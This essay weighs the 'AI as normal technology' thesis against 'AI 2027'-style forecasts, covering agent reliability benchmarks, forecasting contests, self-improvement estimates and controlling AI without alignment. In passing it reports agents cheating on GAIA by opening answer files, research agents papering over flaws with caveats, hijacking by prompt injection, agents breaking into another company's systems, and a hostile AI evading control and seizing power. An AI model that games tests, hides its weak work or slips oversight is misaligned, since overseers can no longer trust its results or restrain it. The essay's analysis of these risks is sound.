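The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over about 24 months, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, changed the format of data, and asked the agents how confident they were in their finished work.

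For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Five successful runs out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. The least accurate agent in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gets 16.7% of tasks right but scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes, higher than ten of the other 14 agents.

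The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, since an average could hide a rare disaster. Narayanan said in his keynote that accuracy "shot up" over the period while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when someone reworded the request. Recent models were better at judging their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

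### How much the reliability scores show

Four outside readers noticed an error in the first version of the work. Its formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored no better than one that succeeded three times. Published scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75% in that version and now range from 55% to 87%, although the team has also added newer models. The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a file containing the answers or looking them up online. The general trend remained after the team fixed these problems, which makes it more believable.

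The two trends differ less than "five or ten percentage points" suggests, because reliability had less room to rise. Across the agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent closes 76% of the gap between the least accurate agent and a perfect score, while the most reliable agent closes 58% of the equivalent gap for reliability. Reliability had less room partly because robustness, which makes up a third of the reliability score, is already above 0.9 for 12 of the 15 agents. These figures compare agents rather than measuring change over time, so they don't contradict Narayanan's number.

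The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, so better models tend to be more reliable. The team accepts that a perfectly accurate agent would be consistent, but says that current agents are far from perfect and that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways.

Other researchers have measured the gap more simply, by comparing the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in three tries with the share it solves all three times. An agent with an independent 70% chance of success on each try would score 97% on the first measure and 34% on the second. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, found drops of about this size, with the second score between a third and a half of the first. Many of the models also failed roughly half the tasks on all three tries, so they lacked capability as well as reliability.

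In *Claw-Eval* (2026), researchers caused up to 60% of an agent's tool calls to fail or stall. The share of tasks it solved at least once barely changed, but the share it solved every time fell sharply. Even the most robust of the three models, Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 56.5% of tasks in all three attempts at the highest failure rate. The Princeton team probably reached a more reassuring conclusion about tool failures because it caused fewer of them and measured average accuracy.

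Critics of the normal technology thesis don't necessarily dispute the gap, and *AI is not normal technology* counts it among Narayanan and Kapoor's good points. It is harder to tell how long the gap will last, and its size is a poor guide to that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an agent's success over repeated tries describes the current model and doesn't predict or limit what it could do after more training. If a model sometimes finds the right solution, its developers can train it to do so more often.

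*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Princeton group and others, bears on Cotra's theory that AI mainly needs to notice its own mistakes. Nadgir and colleagues had agents rerun the code behind published scientific papers. They repeated the tasks with five OpenAI models and found that the more accurate agents were also more consistent, though they warn that the sample is small. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their stated confidence averaged 32%, and no agent's confidence distinguished its successes from its failures better than chance.

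These agents became quite dependable without being able to judge their own work, which counts somewhat against Cotra's theory. But rating finished work is different from catching a mistake while working. The agents were less confident after seeing more error messages, though the number of messages was unrelated to whether they succeeded. This suggests that they were better at recovering from errors than they realised.

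In their newsletter post *New Paper*, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say how they might be wrong. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. They also say that agents working alone on high-stakes tasks would need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate before reliability stopped mattering. Cotra had objected to this picture of progress, in which agents slowly and laboriously gain one nine after another. The tracker can't show who is right, since its most accurate agent completes only 80% of tasks correctly and so has not yet reached the first nine (90%).

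### What would change Narayanan's mind

Narayanan told Cotra that the speed limit was too broad for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but that people could test it by collecting indicators and using judgement. He agreed to several indicators during the conversation.

| Possible evidence | Narayanan's response in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Skills transfer well from games to open-ended tasks, or simulations become truly convincing | "very much a point against the speed limit thesis" |
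| Developers create a real-world skill, such as driving or wedding planning, mostly in a laboratory | Would be the "most convincing" experiment |
| A small team builds an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, but it is too slow and expensive to sell | "super convincing" |
| A fairly general personal assistant works out of the box in 2025 or 2026 | "would definitely be a big shift" |

Transfer is hard to check because, as Cotra said, outsiders don't know what the companies train their models on. Nadgir and colleagues came closest to checking it when they gave agents papers from physics, engineering and economics instead of the mix of fields in their main test. The best agents again scored near the top, but the task was the same in each field, so this required much less transfer than going from video games to legal work. In July 2026 Narayanan still thought AI was much better at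 tasks with answers that someone can check.

There is also no clear case of developers teaching an AI a messy real-world skill mainly in a laboratory. Narayanan's group has started to test agents outside the usual benchmarks, beginning with a trial in which agents had to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store. Such trials can show whether an agent has a skill, but not whether it learned the skill from simulations or from real users.

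Cotra's expensive but reliable agent would show that more computing power can make agents more reliable. Narayanan said in 2025 that he had seen nothing to suggest this would work without new ideas. Later evidence is mildly encouraging for Cotra. Rabanser and colleagues found that models which reason before answering are generally more reliable than those that don't, though their reliability has improved less than their accuracy. In tests by Nadgir and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 92% of tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 97% at its highest, a difference of two tasks out of 39. Neither result is close to showing that an agent could be trusted to plan a wedding.

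The personal assistant is the easiest indicator to check because it has a deadline. Cotra described an assistant that could send emails and book flights, and that worked well enough for Narayanan to want to use it. By autumn 2026 people could choose from many assistants. Caplan (2026), in *How I’m Using AI Agents*, was testing a dozen. In one week they had booked his train tickets, briefed him on his email and found an important contract he had overlooked. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found an assistant called Instinct extremely good but worried about his privacy. Newsroom America reported that in November Google began to release a mode for Gemini that can phone businesses and complete purchases.

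In *Can Someone Finally Architect Personal Assistant AI?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in September that companies had promised such assistants for decades and that the technology still broke whenever it went beyond a demonstration. Fox News' *8 seriously annoying tasks you can hand off to an AI agent* (2026) advised users to start small. There is little independent measurement of these assistants. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) gives the company's own assistant 71% for finishing errands and 94% for doing only what its user had agreed to. Companies have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their products, so 71% is not a high figure.

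Cotra's description has mostly come true, since these assistants do the errands she named and have users who want to keep them. Narayanan answered with a stricter condition, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if developers overcame all of the half-dozen barriers within one or two years, even for one application. The barriers included unreliability, cost and *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack an agent that reads it. Google's new mode has spending caps and runs in a sealed-off environment, sensible precautions that suggest the company still expects some things to go wrong.

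His position has also moved a little. In the 2025 essay, he gave booking travel as an example of a task where errors are costly enough to slow learning. In the July 2026 keynote, he said that an agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working automatically and handling high stakes. An assistant that books trains by itself fits this rule only if booking a train counts as low stakes. He gave the keynote before these reviews appeared, and the rule still excludes general-purpose, automatic agents from the jobs where mistakes would matter most.

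Even a very good assistant would settle only part of the argument, because how it learned also matters. Cotra was right about transfer if its makers trained it mostly in simulations. If it instead learned by running errands for millions of users, Narayanan was right that the learning has to happen in the real world but overestimated how long it would take.

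## Superintelligence and AI that improves itself

Slow adoption and slow learning would matter less if AI became far better than people at thinking, especially about how to build better AI. Kokotajlo and Alexander expect this to happen. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI could do most kinds of work much better than the best people, and they don't think it could get around obstacles outside the laboratory by improving itself.

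### Chess, writing and the weather

In a 2025 Bankless podcast debate with Kokotajlo, *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*, Narayanan distinguished tasks like chess from tasks like writing. People are limited in chess by how much they can calculate, so a computer can beat them easily. More calculation helps a writer much less, because people disagree about what good writing is, a writer can only draw on what somebody has already found out about the world, and there is a limit to how persuasive any text can be. He thinks most tasks are like writing, so he expects that a million copies of an AI running at 50 times human speed would soon reach the same limits as a person.

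In the July 2026 keynote on AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan said that no intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because the atmosphere is chaotic. He said that a surprising number of tasks have similar inherent limits, and that people have more or less reached them. He and Kapoor use the term *irreducible error* for the part of a forecaster's error that nobody can remove because the event itself is partly random.

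Whether this rules out superintelligence depends on the definition. Kokotajlo told Narayanan that his definition requires AI to be only slightly better than the best humans at each task, so a low ceiling on writing is no obstacle. But *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the research papers behind "AI 2027", uses a much stronger definition, in which a superintelligence is about twice as far above the best professional as that professional is above the median one, counting in doublings. If the best person in a field gets four times as much done as a typical one, the AI must get sixteen times as much done as the best. Narayanan's argument is a serious problem for this definition in any field where the best people are already near the limit, but hardly a problem for the one Kokotajlo used in the debate.

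Narayanan then asked why AI that was only slightly better than people should speed anything up dramatically. Kokotajlo answered that there would be a great many of these AIs, that they would act on their own, and that "slightly better" was the minimum, since they would be far better at many things. Narayanan thinks the comparison between AI and people is wrong because people work with tools. He says that as long as they keep AI as one of those tools, any improvement in AI makes people more capable too.

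### Whether the limit is at the human level

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that intelligence is poorly defined and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. In his reply with the AI Futures Project, Alexander cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the same objections to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Such puzzles include whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if size means weight. Sensible people ignore them and say that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Alexander grants that there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but he thinks it is true and important that Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew.

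The parody answers the complaint about vagueness well, but it doesn't help settle whether there is a ceiling, because engineers can build a jumbo jet only if physics allows one. Narayanan and Kapoor made a testable prediction on that question. They said AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

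Alexander agrees that forecasting must have some limit but sees no reason for it to lie at the human level, since the best forecasters keep being surpassed. In 1980 the best available forecasters would have been professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified *superforecasters*, a small group who did better than anyone before them, and by about 2015 the forecasting website Metaculus was beating individuals by combining many people's forecasts. Each time, anyone who assumed that the current best was the maximum would have been wrong. Alexander also argues that evolution didn't select people for winning forecasting contests. In a footnote, he concedes that the limits are poorly understood and could be anywhere, including exactly where forecasters are now.

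His history shows that forecasters have kept improving, but not how much further they can improve. A reader who mostly agreed with him made this point in a comment under the post, using the example of athletes: each generation beats the last, but by shrinking margins, as one would expect near a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander had missed their premise. They include training and tools in human ability, and never thought that biology set its limit. They also argue that the irreducible error changes when better polling gives forecasters more information. They think forecasting needs fairly little computation, so a well-trained team with simple software can achieve nearly all the possible accuracy.

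This makes their view more sensible but harder to test. A team that may use any AI can copy its forecast and never do much worse than it. The original prediction mostly avoids this problem because it mentions only simple tools, so a fair test would compare AI working alone with people using something like a spreadsheet and a polling average.

### The forecasting contests of 2026

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, inside software that makes it search for news, split up the research and combine several answers. Alexander tried one for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which he published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026. He asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecaster gave 7% after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A rival company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on the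 wording.

In the same post Alexander returned to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which he said he had thought about longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He called it "a great test case". If AI reaches the level of the best humans and then stops improving, he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least for a while. If it goes far beyond the best humans, he thinks people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

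Later that month, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. On questions from prediction platforms, which often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute described the results as parity rather than a win for AI.

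Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, so it was comparing AI systems that keep improving with people who were no longer taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer, but it is right that the two groups were not competing at the same time. The institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and admits that the estimate gets less reliable over time.

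Metaculus runs a live contest between a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals in each season, where zero means a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
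| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is so small that chance could easily explain it (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

AI has therefore not meaningfully outperformed a trained human team, and the prediction stands for now. It seemed much more likely to hold in mid-2025. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best forecasters on social and political questions. He changed his mind partly because AI had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the standings he cites don't depend on his opinion. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus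 contest, including first. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote in November that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance" on ordinary questions. There is stronger evidence that they equal it than that they beat it.

Both sides would expect parity at this point. AI that is about to stop at the human level and AI that is about to pass it would get the same scores, and the change between spring and summer was too small to show which is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting because chance plays such a large part in it, and Alexander admits that they chose well. If AI stops improving at forecasting, that will be weak evidence about engineering, where there may be much more room to improve, but if it clearly beats the best teams even at this task, a human-level limit elsewhere will be hard to defend.

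AI forecasters could also matter a great deal without being more accurate. A team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI can bet on hundreds of questions a week on Kalshi, a prediction market. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months. He doubted he could repeat this, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar AIs were competing for the rest. The profit is a problem for Narayanan's view, since speed and diligence were worth a lot even in a task that he doesn't consider similar to chess. But the competition that followed fits what Narayanan told Cotra in 2025, which was that success in business depends on having an edge over competitors, and he couldn't see how an AI would keep one if everyone else could run a copy.

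Persuasion is harder to test. An experiment can measure whether a chatbot changes people's opinions, but the prediction is about getting people to act against their own interests, and a researcher couldn't test that directly without trying to harm the participants. Alexander again argues that someone who had met only the people of one village would not have predicted anyone as persuasive as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. Narayanan may be right that there is a limit to how persuasive a single text can be, but this is less reassuring about a system that can hold millions of conversations and adjust each one to the listener.

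### Where the factor of 25 comes from

In the podcast debate, Narayanan said that most of the economy was like writing "outside of certain areas like AI research itself", which he called "a purely computational problem". This exception is important because everything later in the "AI 2027" story depends on AI mastering AI research.

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into four milestones. For each one, they estimate how much faster algorithmic progress would be than if people worked without AI. *Algorithmic progress* means getting more capable AI from the same computing power. At a factor of 25, a company would make 25 weeks' progress in one week. The dates for the milestones are medians and assume that the first arrives in March 2027.

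| Milestone | What the AI can do | Speed-up | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best engineer's coding, much faster and in many copies | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The best researcher's whole job, much faster and in many copies | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | November 2027 |
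| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 | April 2028 |

The main difficulty in estimating these speed-ups is that AI researchers need computer chips as well as ideas. If everyone at a laboratory suddenly worked 30 times faster with the same chips, they would have only one thirtieth as much computing power for each day's worth of work, and would spend much of their time waiting for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore looked at what researchers expected to happen if they had less computing power, and built up the factor of 25 from there:

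1. Six AI safety researchers answered an informal poll, and their median guess was that with a tenth of the computing power they would work at 60% of their usual speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers at the leading companies would suffer more, and used 40%. They extended this to 22% for one thirtieth of the computing power. Working 30 times faster at 22% efficiency gives a speed-up of about 7.
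2. There would also be about 30 times as many AI researchers as there had been human ones. They guessed that this would help by a factor of 3, since extra staff can design and watch experiments more carefully but can't create more chips.
3. Every AI would be as good as the best human researcher. Eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave a median guess that a company staffed entirely by people like its best researcher would go 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by people like its median researcher. A real company is somewhere between the two, so Kokotajlo and Lifland used a factor of 2.5, which is halfway in the sense that 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.
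4. Copies of the same AI would share the same blind spots. They guessed that this would cost anywhere from 5% to 75% of the speed, or roughly half.

Multiplying 7 by 3, by 2.5 and by a half gives about 26.

The first adjustment makes the result more cautious. If they had kept the poll's answer of 60% and assumed that each further cut in computing power reduces speed by the same proportion, the first step would have given about 14 instead of 7.

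Kokotajlo and Lifland checked the answer against an earlier survey, in which five current or former employees of AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. The typical answer was that AI progress would go about five times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this, because about half of progress comes from using more chips and they were counting only algorithms. They then multiplied it by the same 2.5 and got 24. They were surprised that the two results agreed so closely, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations include the 2.5 and depend on a handful of people's guesses about a hypothetical company.

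In a third method, they listed the separate benefits of AI researchers and multiplied them, which gave 417. They understandably set this aside because it felt too high, but they had used the same kind of list to get the factor of 5 for the superhuman coder. Their range for the main method is 8 to 139. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment because there isn't enough evidence to do without it.

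Kokotajlo and Lifland think that people working alone would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. With AI doing the research, their median is about four months. But their 80% range for the 19-year estimate is 2.3 to 380 years, and their range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Their estimates therefore allow for AI automating its own research and then making slow progress for decades. Readers could easily miss this because the story gives every event a month.

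### Why self-improvement matters more to Alexander

Alexander and his colleagues expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years. They think this would lead to models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's judgements about what AI can't do would no longer matter. They therefore call self-improvement their key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and complain that the two treat it as a minor issue in their essay.

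Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement began, because developers already use AI heavily to build AI. They also worried that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas struggle more to become established in fields that publish more papers. If so, AI might produce a lot of research without producing many new ideas. Alexander agreed that this was a risk and that progress would be continuous, but argued that continuous progress can still be dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

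Their main argument is still that the important bottlenecks lie outside AI systems. Narayanan used medicine as an example in the keynote. Even if a very clever AI designs a new drug, the clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He treated self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate kinds of progress, and said that none implies another.

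He also said that people use "self-improvement" to mean very different things. An AI might try thousands of small changes to its own design and keep the ones that work, which he dismissed as "glorified hyperparameter search", meaning an automatic search for the best settings. Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas go into AI. He thinks companies may soon achieve something like the first, and that it could make AI much faster and cheaper to run.

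The distinction is useful, but it also shows how much Narayanan and Kapoor depend on the stronger kind not happening soon. An AI that could replace an entire scientific community would probably be good at many other things, including finding ways around bottlenecks that people had considered fixed. They seem to recognise this in a footnote to the guide, where they write that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". Self-improvement is therefore at least partly a crux for them too, because it should make no difference to whether they were right if every important bottleneck lay outside the AI.

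### Agents that tried to do AI research

Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped test how close AI is to the stronger kind of self-improvement. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the team gave AI agents the main research questions from unpublished AI papers by two groups of researchers, along with thousands of dollars for computing and six days to write papers of their own. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the human authors, who had thought about the questions for months, could judge the results.

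The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other complained that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what the team learned from reading the agents' logs for more than a hundred hours. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but gave them up after testing them on poor or made-up data. They had dropped their most ambitious goals by the end of the first day and never fundamentally changed course. AI review tools available to the agents found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of doing better experiments.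 Both agents stopped hours before the deadline with more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

This evidence is vivid but limited. The team tested only two papers, and the reviewers were co-authors of the evaluation who knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge most of these problems, and say that their well-known views on self-improvement could have influenced the work. Their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their first ideas. If the agents got stuck, better software around the model might fix the problem without a better model.

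Narayanan and Kapoor use *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computing, to explain why such failures could hold back the whole process. Narayanan's example of the fast surgeon in a slow hospital illustrates the same idea. If agents did 90% of AI research a hundred times faster and the other 10% took as long as before, research as a whole would go about nine times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reason in the same way, assuming that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about a hundredfold and concluding that research would go only five times faster.

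Both sides think that choosing experiments is harder to automate than running them. Kokotajlo and Lifland's reason is that it is harder to tell whether someone has chosen well. They give only a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, and a 30% chance that closing the gap between the two will take new science as well as engineering. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long this will take. If there is a gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people alone would need about four years to close it, and that AI coders would cut this to months. The failed papers show that the gap existed in 2026 but not how long it will last, so the team plans to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

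### How much AI companies let AI decide

When Cotra and Narayanan talked in 2025, Cotra's main worry was that AI companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, while the outside world saw only modest products. She asked Narayanan to imagine having full access to the companies' internal records and finding that staff were rapidly deferring to AI in many areas, perhaps letting it lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and "would substantially change my views".

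Cotra described a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because any firm that doesn't follow its AI's strategy loses to firms that do. Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world", but gradually, over decades. So he would be surprised if companies came to defer to AI quickly, starting inside the AI companies.

Public evidence mostly shows how much work AI does in these companies, rather than how far the companies trust its judgement. Alexander cited a 2025 statement by the head of Microsoft that AI already wrote 30% of the company's code. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI companies have used agents productively to make their systems more efficient. In both cases people can test the work, so they don't have to trust the AI's judgement, but a manager who lets AI decide which research project to fund has no such test. These examples fall well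 short of what Cotra described, though she doubted that outsiders would ever see the records that would settle the matter. Narayanan supported rules to make companies more transparent, and called the scenario unlikely because he thinks much of AI's learning has to happen through deployment.

### The mathematics of November 2026

In the July keynote, Narayanan predicted that self-improvement would not soon lead to humanlike AI, because AI was still much better at tasks with verifiable results. He called creativity the "epitome of an unverifiable task". He said that AI seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which a scientist connects two apparently unrelated fields, though there might be a few exceptions in narrow areas such as the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical puzzles.

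Four months later, on 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported the proof the next day. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

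Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that on 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows with their size. Doubling the length of each side takes eight times as much work with the method taught in schools, about 5.2 times as much with the best method known before 2026, and about 4.8 times as much with the new one. The proof also shows that no method can have a lower exponent.

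These results support what Narayanan said about verifiable tasks, since proofs that a computer can check are among the easiest things to verify. On 10 November Kapoor and colleagues had written of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, and two weeks later AI's performance on verifiable tasks had become much more impressive.

They count against what he said about creativity. The Riemann hypothesis is not a narrow puzzle. A proof checker can confirm a finished argument but can't show which of countless approaches to try, and for more than 160 years mathematicians who would have recognised a correct proof failed to find one. At least in mathematics, AI seems able to learn to be creative even though nobody knows how to measure creativity, because developers can reward it for correct proofs.

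It is less clear how much of the creativity was Claude's. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That sounds a little like what Narayanan calls "co-superintelligence", in which people working with AI stay ahead of AI working alone, though Alpöge had fallen behind Claude by the end. The matrix result fits this idea less well. OpenAI's AI generated the proof, and many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the AI did more than follow the consensus. The result also weakens the worry that automated research would only produce more work on popular ideas.

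Neither result shows that AI can choose a worthwhile question or tell when a disappointing experiment deserves another try, which is where the agents failed in July. Mathematicians had chosen both questions long before. How much this matters for self-improvement depends on how closely AI research resembles proving theorems. Some of it is similar, because a company can train a model with a new algorithm and measure whether it performs better for the same computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor of 25 measures this kind of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will speed up such work, but they expect the gains to be narrow, and they list how far those gains can go as the first question researchers need to answer.

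## Keeping AI under control without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even very capable AI from doing great harm by limiting what they let it do. Kokotajlo and Alexander think such limits could work for a while, but they expect companies to apply them badly and doubt the limits would restrain AI much cleverer than the people overseeing it. For a year the two sides could only argue about hypothetical systems, until hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026.

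### Capability, power and phishing

Narayanan distinguishes an AI system's *capability* (what it can do) from its *power* (what people permit it to do). For example, a bank could have an AI that could run its whole lending business and still require a person to approve every large loan. When Narayanan debated Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025, one of the hosts gave legal status and the ability to accumulate wealth as examples of things a society could deny to any AI, however clever.

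Most of the people who would enforce these limits work outside AI companies. Narayanan has in mind schools, banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies, each of which decides how much to let AI do unsupervised. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, he and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

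One of their examples is phishing, the use of emails to trick people into giving away passwords or money. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief without a great deal of information about the person asking. Giving it access to that person's private information would break *least privilege*, a basic rule of computer security under which each part of a system gets only the access it needs.

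In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defences against phishing belong where the attacks arrive, rather than in the model. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block malicious websites, and employers can train their staff. None of these defences depends on which model wrote the email, or whether one did.

For AI that malfunctions by itself, they recommend *auditing* and *monitoring*. Auditing means checking how well a system does what it is supposed to do, before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring means watching the system in use so that a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. They don't oppose alignment, and credit it with making chatbots less harmful and less biased, but they don't want safety to depend on it.

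Phishing is a good example of misuse, in which a human attacker with limited skill and time uses AI as a tool. It is less helpful for thinking about an AI with aims of its own, which might look for a way around the filter.

### Alexander's comparison with spies

Alexander focuses on that weakness in the reply he wrote with the AI Futures Project. He borrows a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides threats to computer security into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, and everyone else. A good password and some care with email will stop everyone else, but an ordinary person can't stop Mossad. Alexander compares Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to using secure web pages against Mossad, whereas his own plan is to "avoid having Mossad want to kill us in the first place".

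People who protect ordinary computers assume that some parts of the system, such as the spam filter, aren't working against them, that attackers won't spend a government's resources on one target, and that hackers can't overthrow the legal system. A hostile superintelligence might violate all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies already have to work without some of them. The CIA, for example, has to worry about whether its own employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is.

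Alexander thinks control is useful while AI is close to human level. In the hopeful ending of "AI 2027", a mediocre control system helps people survive long enough to find something better. He also accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Alexander's comparison with espionage supports control more than he suggests. An agency that can't be sure of anyone's loyalty also restricts which files each employee can open and records who opened them. Avoiding Mossad's hostility is also a goal rather than a method, and both sides later agreed in their joint statement that alignment is unsolved. Alexander gives a good reason to want loyal AI, but until somebody knows how to build it, people have to rely largely on control.

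### Whether capability leads to power

Kokotajlo told Narayanan that an AI can in principle be capable without having power, but he expects politics to give capable AIs power. He thinks that once an American company has superintelligence, it will tell the government that China is building its own and will use it throughout the Chinese economy and armed forces. He expects the government to give the company what it wants, perhaps after lobbying by AIs that are more persuasive than any human lobbyist.

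Narayanan agreed that the companies would lobby for such things, which he called incompatible with democracy, but he thought they were less powerful than people suppose. Americans are apprehensive about AI, and he expected a public backlash big enough to stop an authoritarian partnership between the companies and the state. He also pointed out that the government wouldn't have to ban anything, because Kokotajlo's scenario requires it to subsidise AI companies and create special economic zones for them, and it could decline to do so.

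Kokotajlo then compared superintelligence to a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at everything. The aliens set up a rich and probably well-armed colony, and their population doubles every six months, so they would outnumber humanity in about six and a half years. He thought people might at least band together against real aliens, whereas AI companies would assure everyone, including themselves, that their AIs were under control.

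Narayanan replied that "all of that is a choice", since people would have to let whole groups of AI systems work unsupervised and give them control over resources. He first said that this was a choice "we will not make", then corrected himself to say that we don't have to make it. The corrected claim does not contradict Kokotajlo, who was predicting what people would choose and had already granted that they could choose otherwise.

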